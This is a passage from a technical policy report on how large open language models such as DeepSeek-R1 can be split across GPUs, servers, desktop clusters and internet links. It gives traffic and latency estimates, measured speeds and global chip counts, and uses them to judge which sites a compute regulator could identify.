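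Operators can combine the two methods. For example, the 8-bit version of R1 needs two H100 servers, and each could hold half of the layers and split every layer across its eight GPUs. One token would then take about 1.4 ms for reading weights and 3.7 ms for all-reduces at 30 µs each, so one user could in theory get nearly 200 tokens a second. Because the all-reduces stay inside the servers, the link between the servers would carry only 2.8 MB a second at that speed, or about 22 Mbit/s. With 256 users at 20 tokens a second each, it would carry about 0.6 Gbit/s plus the traffic for their prompts. An assessor therefore can't rule out that two such servers could share a model just because the network between them is modest.

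### Expert parallelism

In expert parallelism, the experts are spread over all the chips, and each token has a home chip that computes its attention. In each layer with experts, the home chip sends the token's activations to the chips that hold the eight chosen experts. Those chips run the experts on the activations and send back the results.

R1's first three layers have no separate experts, which leaves 58 layers with two exchanges each, or 116 per token. DeepSeek sends activations out at 8 bits and returns the results at 16. If all eight experts are on other chips, the traffic is

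7,168 × (1 + 2) bytes × 8 experts × 58 layers ≈ 10 MB per token

Zhao and colleagues also count the one expert that every token uses, but an operator can avoid sending data to it between chips by keeping a copy on each one.

The 10 MB for expert parallelism is the total across all chips, while the 3.06 MB for tensor parallelism is for each of eight chips. For 256 users on eight chips, each chip would send at most about 320 MB with expert parallelism and 784 MB with tensor parallelism. Expert parallelism sends less because it moves a token's data only to the chips that need it.

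Expert parallelism is less attractive for a single user. The delays are nearly as frequent as in tensor parallelism, and the work is uneven, since some chips hold several of the chosen experts and others none. R1's configuration guarantees uneven work in some layouts. It sorts the 256 experts into eight groups and lets a token use experts from at most four groups. If each of eight chips holds one group, at least four chips have no chosen expert to run in any given layer.

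DeepSeek introduced that limit to save network traffic. It places one group on each server, so a token's experts are never on more than four servers. The home chip sends one copy to each of those servers, and NVLink distributes it within the server. This cuts the traffic on the slower network from as many as eight copies to at most four, or about 5 MB per token for R1. DeepSeek uses this forwarding in training, but in its public service the network cards carry all the expert traffic directly, because forwarding would occupy parts of the GPU needed for arithmetic.

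Sending activations out at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the outbound traffic. DeepSeek's engineers also designed a number format to compress the results on the way back. It preserved accuracy well, but they did not use it because encoding and decoding added 50 to 100 percent overhead to the exchange. They do overlap communication with computation by dividing the users into two groups, so that the network carries data for one group while the chips compute for the other.

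DeepSeek's service runs prefill and decode on different groups of chips, so the prefill group must also send the KV cache to the decode group after reading a prompt. At R1's 70 KB per token, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is about 700 MB. Sending it takes 14 ms at 50 GB/s and 5.6 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, but this happens only once per prompt.

### Whether activations are too large for ordinary networks

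The first commenter in the 2023 thread argued that activations are too large to send over ordinary networks. The three methods compare as follows for R1 on eight chips or stages.

| Method | Data per token | Exchanges that must wait for one another | Transfer time for a 10,000-token prompt at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 3.06 MB from each chip | 122 | 4 minutes |
| Expert parallelism | up to 10 MB in total | 116 | up to 1 minute 40 seconds |
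| Pipeline parallelism | 14 KB at each boundary | 7, plus returning the token | 1.1 seconds per boundary |

The commenter was right about tensor parallelism, but for one user, the number of waits is a bigger problem than the amount of data. Over links with a 20 ms delay, R1 would produce less than one token every two seconds even with unlimited bandwidth.

The argument fails for a pipeline in the decode phase, because a 1 Gbit/s link carries 14 KB in about a tenth of a millisecond. Bandwidth would not be the constraint even on a link a hundred times slower. Long prompts are an intermediate case, because every boundary must carry all 143 MB of activations. This causes a minor delay at gigabit speed but a long one over a home connection.

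*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, 2025) measures the same trade-off. Tensor parallelism sends a lot of data over the network but responds fastest for short sequences, while pipeline parallelism sends the least data but takes longer in total. A slow network therefore limits how fast each user gets an answer more than it prevents a large model from running. A regulator who sets a threshold for link speed is in effect choosing a response speed, and may still miss slower copies of the same model.

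### Measured speeds on fast and slow links

The clearest measurements come from small hardware. Bhimani and colleagues at the University of Delaware connected two desktop machines built on NVIDIA's DGX Spark design, each with 128 GB of memory, through 200-gigabit network ports. In July 2026, the machines communicated over TCP, the usual internet protocol. In the autumn, the team switched to RDMA, which lets network cards move data between machines with little involvement from the operating system. The time for an 8 KB all-reduce fell from 143 µs to 27 µs.

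Switching from TCP to RDMA raised the maximum throughput of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 1.68 to 2.58 with tensor parallelism, but by only 4 to 7 percent with a pipeline. This made tensor parallelism the better choice over RDMA, whereas the pipeline had been better over TCP. The team also changed its software, one of the machines and the cabling between the two campaigns, so not all of the gain is due to RDMA. But a single machine, which uses no network, performed within about 1 percent of its earlier results. The model needs 64 all-reduces per token, so faster all-reduces should save about 7.4 ms per token, which is close to the 7 to 11 ms that the three versions saved.

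Both campaigns used the same type of network port, so rated link speed alone would not have predicted the difference. In the July campaign, the machines fell back to TCP because their default software did not set up the faster protocol. Site inspectors would have to check the network's configuration as well as the hardware's capabilities.

With the faster setup, the 16-bit Llama model produced 25 tokens a second for one user with tensor parallelism, compared with 13 on either a pipeline or a single machine. The two desktops, neither of which had NVLink, also ran a 4-bit version of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model with about a third as many weights as R1. It produced about 17 tokens a second for one user with tensor parallelism and 11 with a pipeline.

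For prompts, the ranking was less clear. Tensor parallelism made short prompts slower on the Llama model, because the all-reduces took more time than the second machine saved. The pipeline was usually faster for prompts of about 8,000 tokens. These results differ from those of an earlier review of two such machines, which found that a pipeline had 2.2 times the throughput of tensor parallelism for a 120-billion-weight model at a large batch size. That review did not state which network protocol it used, and Bhimani and colleagues could not determine why the results differed.

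Larger systems show similar limits. Singhania and colleagues ran Llama models with 70 and 405 billion weights on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with four A100 GPUs per server. With tensor parallelism, the 70-billion-weight model got no faster beyond 16 GPUs. Going from eight GPUs to 16 reduced arithmetic time but made communication take about 1.6 times as long. Combining tensor and pipeline parallelism was faster for many long prompts, while tensor parallelism alone was faster for long answers.

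Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication took 30 to 40 percent of decode time even on eight A100s connected by NVLink in one server. The links reached only about 150 GB/s during decode, out of a rated 600 GB/s for both directions combined, because the messages were too small to use more. Bandwidth rose to 250 GB/s in prefill, where the messages are larger.

To find the most that a perfect interconnect could increase speed, Taneja and colleagues removed the all-reduces, which made the output useless. On eight H200s, throughput rose by 43 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and by 21 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than half the size of R1. Most of the larger model's running time therefore went to other work, such as reading weights.

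Good software already gets high speeds out of one server. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user for GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, on a single B200 server. TileRT, the program used, turns the whole decode step into one continuous GPU program that computes, reads memory and communicates at the same time. R1 is smaller and also fits on such a server, and when it runs on just one, the speed of the network between servers does not matter.

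### Making all-reduces faster, smaller or less frequent

Small all-reduces consist mostly of delay, so removing steps can speed them up. Chips normally wait for one another at a checkpoint before an all-reduce and again after it. Taneja and colleagues found that these checkpoints account for 32 to 62 percent of the time for small messages. Their method, SiFAR, alternates between two areas of memory, so a chip can write new results while others are still reading the old ones. It also has the network switch do the addition. Each chip starts fetching data before confirming that the others are ready, then checks the result and repeats the exchange if it started too early. SiFAR raised throughput on eight GPUs by 19 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

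Between servers, the order of the messages matters more. A ring of 128 GPUs in 32 servers needs 254 steps in sequence. In Singhania and colleagues' method, the GPUs inside each server first combine their data. Each server then swaps data with one partner, then with a partner two places away, then four, and so on, so that 32 servers finish the exchange in five steps. Finally, the GPUs inside each server share the total. The method completed batches of long answers from the 405-billion-weight Llama up to 1.72 times as fast. On a more realistic mix of requests to the 70-billion-weight model, throughput was 4 to 36 percent higher than with the standard all-reduce.

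Neither method reduces the amount of data. *ECHO* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) does so by sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. However, an all-reduce has to add the numbers up, and a sum of 4-bit numbers doesn't fit into 4 bits. In ECHO, each chip therefore collects one segment of the list from all the others, adds up the values at high precision, rounds the totals to 4 bits and sends them out. Each all-reduce adds a rounding error, and these errors can build up over a hundred or more all-reduces. They reduced the accuracy of earlier 4-bit methods, one of which lowered Gemma 2 27B's score on a science test from 62.4 to 57.5. ECHO measures each error and corrects for it in later all-reduces. Average accuracy over seven tests stayed within 0.4 points of the 16-bit version for Qwen3-8B and within 1.7 points for Llama 3 8B.

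On messages of 1 GB, ECHO was 2.09 times as fast as the standard 16-bit all-reduce. With ECHO, the first token of an answer arrived up to 1.16 times as fast on idle links and up to 1.44 times as fast on busy ones. For R1, 4-bit messages could cut the transfer time for the 10,000-token prompt at 1 Gbit/s from about four minutes to about one, if accuracy held up in a much larger model. A single user would still wait almost as long for each next token, because the 122 delays would remain.

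Another group of methods overlaps communication with computation. The software divides a batch into parts and computes one part while the data for another is in transit, much as DeepSeek does with its experts. This works well for long prompts and large batches, but Taneja and colleagues explain that with only a few users there is too little computation to fill the transfer time. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports that none of the widely used programs vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM overlaps tensor-parallel communication by default.

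Developers can also design a model that needs less communication. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) introduces CAAT-Net, an architecture in which the chips add up only some of the activations and each keeps its own version of the rest. This makes the all-reduces smaller without changing the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic. The developer has to train the model this way, so the method does not reduce traffic for R1 or other existing models. If future developers adopt it, an estimate of traffic based only on the number of layers and activations would be too high.

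## Deciding which data centres and smaller clusters qualify

An assessor can test a particular site by combining the memory count and the traffic count. The test starts with the high-bandwidth domain, the group of accelerators connected by the fastest links, usually one server or one rack.

1. Choose the model, the number of bits per weight, the number of simultaneous conversations and the speed each conversation needs.
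2. Add up the memory for weights, cache and working space. If one high-bandwidth domain has that much, the network between servers doesn't matter, and only the speed of the memory remains to check.
3. If no single domain is large enough, see whether several together are. Then estimate the time per token for the way the operator would split the model, and compare it with the speed from step 1.

For the third step, a rough estimate is

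time per token = time to read the weights + number of waits × delay + data sent ÷ bandwidth

The choices in step 1 matter a great deal, because people use "can run" for at least three different standards.

### Three standards of "can run"

The lowest standard is that the model produces any output. A server with enough storage for the weights can meet this standard without fast links, even if it reads the weights from a drive and generates less than one token per second.

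The next standard is a usable speed for one user. Twenty tokens a second, or 50 ms per token, is a reasonable threshold, since DeepSeek's public service ran at about that speed in early 2025. If eight H100s split R1 by tensor parallelism, each of the 122 waits per token can take up to 0.4 ms. In a pipeline of eight H100s, each wait can take nearly 5 ms, which any network inside a building can manage.

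Fast links matter most for the highest standard, which is serving millions of people cheaply. An accelerator costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the operator wants to process many tokens each time the chip reads the weights. Keeping a TPU v5e busy takes about 240 tokens per read. Each of R1's experts processes only one token in 32 on average, so giving every expert 240 tokens takes about 7,700 simultaneous conversations. If each conversation is 5,000 tokens long, their caches alone would fill 34 H100s.

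The operator therefore has to use expert parallelism across many accelerators, which creates a lot of traffic between them. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that hardware designers for such models should focus less on speeding up attention and more on fast interconnects and spreading the load evenly across the chips.

Published speeds for R1 are consistent with this, although none of them isolates the effect of the links. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA lists 556 tokens a second per GPU for a server of eight H200s that had to meet limits on response time. It lists 2,327 for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs and 2,907 for a GB300 rack, but the GPUs in those racks are also newer and faster. vLLM's developers kept the H200 but spread DeepSeek's experts over several servers, and reached 2,200 tokens a second per GPU. NVIDIA's single H200 server reached only 1,253 per GPU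 even without limits on response time, though the software and the requests were different.

### DeepSeek's own service

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for 24 hours of its service in late February 2025. V3 and R1 together occupied 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links. The service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. For 56 percent of the tokens it read, it reused results stored on disk from earlier prompts instead of computing them again.

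Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes separate prefill and decode services, each with its own load balancers. A prefill server read about 73,700 tokens a second and a decode server wrote about 14,800. Dividing the daily totals by these rates gives roughly 96 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together match the average of 227. Each answer arrived at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 answers were in progress at any moment, or about 700 per decode server.

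At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole service cost $87,072 a day, or 52 cents per million tokens generated, including the cost of processing the prompts.

Other teams have built similar services on ordinary servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the developers of the serving program SGLang reached 22,300 output tokens a second per server, using 12 servers of eight H100s each. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a service whose decode groups have only 16 GPUs, partly to limit traffic between servers. Those GPUs were H20s, which do arithmetic much more slowly than H100s, and each server generated 5,700 tokens a second. Cheap service therefore needs good links between servers, but not a 72-GPU rack.

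### Racks, TPU pods and servers

A current rack has more than enough memory for any open model and meets all three standards. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave ran R1 on 68 GPUs of a GB200 rack and handled 16,384 queries at once, at about 27 tokens a second each. Operators can also connect racks. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports 2.5 million tokens a second for R1 on four GB300 racks connected by InfiniBand. Each rack can hold its own copy of R1, though, so the links between racks may have carried little traffic.

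Google connects its TPUs with direct links in pods that can contain thousands of chips. PaLM, an early example of one model spread over such a group, ran on 64 TPUs in 2022. Wccftech expects Google's TPU 8i to have 288 GB of memory (*Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*). If so, six chips would hold K3's weights. A small part of a pod is therefore enough to run a very large model.

A single server of eight accelerators can also run large models. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* gives one server of eight H200s as the default setup for R1 at 8 bits. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running the 1.6-trillion-weight V4 Pro on eight H20s. With token prediction, one user got 183 to 271 tokens a second, depending on prompt length.

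The fastest speed the team found for NVIDIA's B300 was 384 tokens a second, only 1.42 times the H20's speed, although the B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed. The B300's memory is 1.67 times as fast as the H20's, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed when serving one user. Limiting a chip's arithmetic speed therefore does little to prevent small-scale use of a large model.

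The team also split V4 Pro over two servers as a pipeline. A single user then got 150 to 174 tokens a second, which was slower than on one server, but the split freed memory for more users. One server had room for one conversation with a million tokens of context, and two servers had room for four.

For high throughput, the same team used expert parallelism on 16 GPUs and generated 4,670 tokens a second per server, about 17 times as many as one server generated for a single user. Using more GPUs doesn't always make the service cheaper, since throughput per GPU was often 3 to 17 percent lower with 32 GPUs because more of the traffic had to leave the server.

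### Clusters of desktop machines

In December 2025, Apple lent reviewers sets of four Mac Studios with its M3 Ultra chip. A set had 1.5 TB of memory, which the processor and GPU share, and cost just under $40,000. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, ran Kimi K2 Thinking on it, a model with a trillion weights of which 32 billion are active. AppleInsider lists the speeds from these tests:

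| Model | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 21.1 tokens/s | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion weights) | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

A few connected desktop machines meet the standard for one user with models of this size because Apple added RDMA to its Thunderbolt connection, which cut the delay between machines from 300 µs to under 50 µs. For a model with R1's 122 all-reduces per token, a 300 µs delay adds up to 37 ms per token and a 50 µs delay to 6 ms. A single Mac needs 47 ms for the whole token, so splitting the model this way would have gained almost nothing with the longer delay. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, reports that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens a second over the standard connection and 25 with RDMA.

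The cluster drew under 450 watts in Weinbach's test. Geerling found the software unstable. He could link only four Macs because there seemed to be no Thunderbolt switches, so each Mac needed a cable to every other.

Serving a model from the cluster is much more expensive. If the cluster generated 32.5 tokens a second continuously for three years, the hardware alone would cost about $13 per million tokens, 25 times DeepSeek's figure. Serving several users at once would narrow the gap but not close it.

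Apple (2026) has since released a Mac Studio whose memory is 50 percent faster and holds up to 512 GB, and says four linked machines run up to three times as fast as one. Four of them have about 2 TB of memory, enough for Kimi K3, but having to read 137 GB per token limits them to 35 tokens a second. The M3 cluster ran far below its own limit, so the new machines would probably run K3 at less than half of their 35-token limit, too slowly to reach 20 tokens a second.

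The models that laptops can run are improving too. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs at 5 tokens a second or more on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on a general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The scores are for the uncompressed models, so the laptop versions may be somewhat weaker.

### How much hardware passes the test

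Epoch AI has the most detailed public counts of AI chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the US share of the world's capacity at almost three-quarters in May 2025.

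The first question in this test is how much memory a cluster has, so arithmetic is the wrong measure. Memory can be roughly estimated from chip numbers. NVIDIA had shipped about 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table assumes 80 GB per Hopper chip, 180 GB per Blackwell chip, and eight chips per server.

| Chips shipped by October 2025 | Groups that could hold R1 at 4 bits | Groups that could hold Kimi K3 |
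|---|---|---|
| 4 million Hopper | 500,000 (8 chips each) | 167,000 (24 chips each) |
| 3 million Blackwell | 375,000 (8 chips each) | 188,000 (16 chips each) |

That makes about 875,000 groups for R1 and 355,000 for K3, not counting TPUs, AMD and Huawei chips, or anything NVIDIA has shipped since. The number today is probably well over a million for R1. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

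Most of these groups are in large data centres. If the five biggest owners have 71 percent of them, about 250,000 of the R1 groups in the table belong to other owners. The number of sites is harder to estimate, because Epoch's data show who owns chips but mostly not where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that its map of large data centres covers a minority of the world's AI compute, and that a significant minority of chips belongs to owners it can't list separately. A site needs only one server to qualify for R1, so many universities and medium-sized companies would be on the list.

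The counts also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, with a wide margin of error. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips went to China through Malaysia. Epoch thinks smuggling is too small to close much of the gap between Chinese and US companies. But 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, and a regulator looking for a single copy of a model would have to consider all of them. The data follow purchases by major owners, so they may also miss servers that are resold later. They don't include gaming GPUs or Macs.

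### How visible the sites are

The largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permits, and lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

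Companies build sites on this scale for both training and serving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving and research, which includes training. Its estimates for the five leading developers total about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's AI compute.

Serving can be far less visible. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. At that rate, DeepSeek's whole public service needed about 2.5 megawatts, and two H100 servers running one copy of R1 need about 22 kilowatts. An office building could power the two servers, and satellite images wouldn't reveal them.

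Training isn't always conspicuous either. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, slightly fewer chips than its service used at peak. A more reliable difference between training and serving is that conventional training needs all its chips to work together, while an operator can serve users from many separate sites, each with its own copy of the weights.

### How many copies a site could run

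One set of weights in memory can hold many conversations at once, and each can be an agent working on its own task. For judging danger, the number of simultaneous conversations is therefore more useful than the number of files. The published tests imply very different populations:

| Hardware | Model | Conversations at once | Tokens per second, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Mac Studios | Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 | 28 |
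| One server of eight H20s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 183–271 |
| Two servers of eight H20s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256 | 36 |
| 68 GPUs in a GB200 rack | DeepSeek-R1 | 16,384 | 27 |
| DeepSeek's 227 servers | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | about 93,000 | 20–22 |

Long tasks reduce these numbers. The 16-GPU setup for V4 Pro could hold only 32 conversations with a million tokens of context each. Twice as many GPUs could hold 128, because each GPU then stores fewer experts and has more room for cache.

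DeepSeek's service averaged 51 conversations per H800, with about 5,000 tokens of context. At that rate, a site of 700,000 H100-equivalents could run around 36 million conversations with R1, though far fewer with a larger model or longer tasks. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) makes a worldwide estimate, based on how many GPUs could be supplied with the memory that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives its range as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones.

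Capacity for running AI agents grows faster than chip counts suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that 4.6-fold growth with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power. The speed at which each copy runs also matters. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, expected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

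A register of large clusters is therefore much better at limiting the number of running copies than at ruling out a single copy. At DeepSeek's rate, a million simultaneous conversations with R1 would take about 19,600 H800s and 27 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide in one place, but a few hundred agents would need only a couple of servers.

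## Splitting a model across slow links and the internet

The first commenter in the 2023 thread argued that home upload speeds are too slow for a leading model to run on home computers. Testing this argument requires calculating how much data the computers must send, because a pipeline sends very little per token.

### An estimate for DeepSeek-R1

Suppose eight machines in different cities form a pipeline, and each holds an eighth of R1. At 4 bits, that is 42 GB of weights per machine, which fits on two gaming GPUs with 24 GB each. Each token then needs seven transfers of activations and one short return message. Sending 14 KB at 100 Mbit/s takes a little over 1 ms, so nearly all of the time is delay:

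time per token ≈ 8 × delay + 7 × 1.1 ms

One user gets about six tokens a second with a one-way delay of 20 ms, which is plausible within a continent, and about 2.5 with a delay of 50 ms, which is plausible across an ocean. Reading the weights adds only about 20 ms per token if each machine's memory delivers 1,000 GB a second, as a good gaming GPU's does. Network links with ten times the bandwidth would save 7 ms per token.

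With a long prompt of 10,000 tokens, however, 143 MB must cross each boundary, which takes about 11 seconds at 100 Mbit/s. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a typical home upload speed of around 60 Mbit/s, at which each transfer takes 19 seconds. If the machines pass the prompt along in chunks, these transfers can overlap. Otherwise the user waits for all seven transfers to happen one after another.

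The estimate depends heavily on the number of machines. One 24 GB GPU can hold only three or four of R1's 61 layers at 4 bits, so a chain of single gaming GPUs would need 16 to 21 machines. It would generate two to three tokens a second with a 20 ms delay between machines, and about one with a 50 ms delay. Kimi K3's 93 layers average 17 GB each, so every layer would need its own GPU. A chain of 93 machines would take between two and five seconds per token at the same delays.

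### Experiments over real and simulated links

The best-known experiment is Petals, a system in which volunteers' machines each hold a few consecutive layers of a model. The user's computer picks a chain of machines that together cover the whole model. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on 14 small servers in Europe and North America. The servers belonged to individuals and university labs and had connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. A single user got 0.83 tokens a second. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026), which is about splitting models across ordinary PCs, still cites roughly one step per second for Petals.

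BloomBee, a newer system built on Petals, is designed for home connections of 20 to 500 Mbit/s. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. A 30-billion-weight LLaMA model generated a total of 108 tokens a second for 32 users, or about 3.4 per user.

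*PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also used real links. Its system, Parallax, ran the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B on seven gaming GPUs in separate data centres, with an average delay of only 10 ms. In one heavily loaded test, it completed 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system. The reported response times, in milliseconds, look far too short for complete answers, so the speed for each user is unclear.

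In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) ran BLOOM on 12 virtual servers with simulated links, which let them change bandwidth and delay separately. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s left the speed unchanged at 1.24 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms then reduced it to 0.57. The longer delay added about 80 ms per server for every token, which supports counting delays as the R1 estimate does.

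Old software and an old model design also reduced these speeds. Even on three A100s connected by NVLink in a single server, BLOOM reached only 2.46 tokens a second. It uses all of its weights for each token, nearly five times as many as R1.

Slow links can delay each user's answer much more than they reduce total output. In *Molink*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model across two servers, each with one RTX 4090, with a simulated network delay of 10 ms. With one new request per second, raising the bandwidth from 100 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s increased total output by only 13 percent, from 196 to 222 tokens a second, but cut the average time between a user's tokens by more than three quarters, from 255 to 56 ms.

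Chen and colleagues saw little loss of output until links became quite slow. Without BloomBee's techniques, the 30-billion-weight model generated 104 tokens a second for 32 users at 45 Gbit/s, 102 at 500 Mbit/s, 95 at 250 Mbit/s and about 38 at 20 Mbit/s. These figures are probably optimistic for the real internet, because the simulation seems to have left out its long delays. The transfer time at 500 Mbit/s matches what bandwidth alone would predict.

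Poor planning can cause more delay than the network. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which BLOOM ran on three A100s, divided into nine virtual servers with simulated links, and received 100 requests. Petals took 4.6 to 6.3 seconds per token on average, including waiting, while the researchers' own plan took 1.0 to 2.0 seconds. Sending one token's activations between distant groups of servers took only about 0.12 seconds. Petals had put too many layers on the GPUs and left too little memory for the KV caches of simultaneous users, so new requests had to queue. It put 53 of BLOOM's 70 layers on each full A100, while the researchers put 41.

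| Experiment | Model | Machines | Links | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2022 | BLOOM, 176 billion weights | 14 servers | real, 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 |
| Borzunov and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 servers | simulated, 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms round trip | 1.4–1.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion | 9 virtual servers | simulated, 100 Mbit/s and 100 ms between groups | 0.5–1.0, including waiting |
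| Tong and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | 7 gaming GPUs | real, about 10 ms | unclear |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | 2 servers | simulated, 100 Mbit/s, 10 ms | 4–10 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 GPUs | real, 280–643 Mbit/s | 3.4 |

The largest model in the table has about a quarter as many weights as R1. The closest thing to a test with R1 itself is a project by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for pooling GPUs over the internet. The launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), invited contributors with anything from a consumer GPU to a large cluster to help generate training data with R1's May 2025 update and other models. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs took part over three days and that the project produced four million answers.

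But R1 ran on data-centre servers rather than home computers. The company set it up to run on either one server with eight H200s or a pipeline of two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. Its published example settings allow only the single server, so it is uncertain how much of R1's output came from pairs of servers connected over the internet. At least 736 of the GPUs were in eight-GPU data-centre servers. The project shows that strangers can pool hardware to run a large model, but it is weak evidence that they can do so with gaming PCs.

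### What makes a scattered model faster

Reducing the number of stages helps a single user most, because each stage removed also removes a network delay. When Petals stored BLOOM's weights at 8 bits instead of 16, the number of 8 GB GPUs needed fell from 44 to 22, which halved the delay per token. Parallax plans for as few stages as possible and keeps each chain within one region. BloomBee can move the KV cache into a machine's ordinary memory, which makes room for more layers on the GPU. In one test, this let two GPUs replace three and raised output by 22 percent at 20 Mbit/s. For R1, four machines with at least 84 GB each for weights would generate 5 to 12 tokens a second, not counting computing time, which is about twice as fast as eight machines.

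Compressing the activations mainly helps with long prompts and many users. Petals rounds them to 8 bits, which halves the traffic, and Borzunov and colleagues noticed no effect on the quality of the text. Chen and colleagues consider such rounding risky, so BloomBee compresses the activations without losing any information. Each activation is two bytes long, and the first byte follows more regular patterns than the second, so BloomBee separates the two before compressing them. This shrank activations from a 13-billion-weight model to 46 percent of their original size, compared with 69 percent for a standard compression program.

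With the 30-billion-weight model, the saving was only a quarter. Output rose by 18 percent at 20 Mbit/s, but there was no benefit at 500 Mbit/s. For one R1 user, halving the size of the activations would save about half a millisecond per boundary and cut the 11-second transfer of a long prompt to less than six seconds.

Operators can also keep several groups of requests in progress at once, much as DeepSeek does in its data centres. This raised BloomBee's output by 5 percent at 250 Mbit/s and 40 percent at 20 Mbit/s. Combined with compression, it raised output at 20 Mbit/s by 76 percent. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) explains that splitting users into groups gains nothing when the network is not the bottleneck, because small groups take nearly as long to decode as large ones. BloomBee therefore switches the method off at 500 Mbit/s and above. The method does not speed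 up a single conversation.

Drafting several tokens ahead, as DeepSeek's prediction module does, can speed up a single conversation, because the large model checks them all in one trip through the chain. The cost is that each trip carries more data. If computing time is ignored, a formula from Chen and colleagues gives the bandwidth above which drafting saves time:

bandwidth ≈ users × (tokens sent − tokens kept) × bytes per token ÷ ((tokens kept − 1) × delay)

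"Tokens sent" and "tokens kept" are averages per user per trip. With R1's own prediction module, each trip would send two tokens and keep about 1.8. For one user and a 20 ms delay, drafting would then speed up generation on links faster than about 1.4 Mbit/s, which almost any connection exceeds. The eight-machine chain's speed would rise to between 4 and 10 tokens a second. If 32 users each sent 20 candidates and kept three, the threshold would be about 1.6 Gbit/s.

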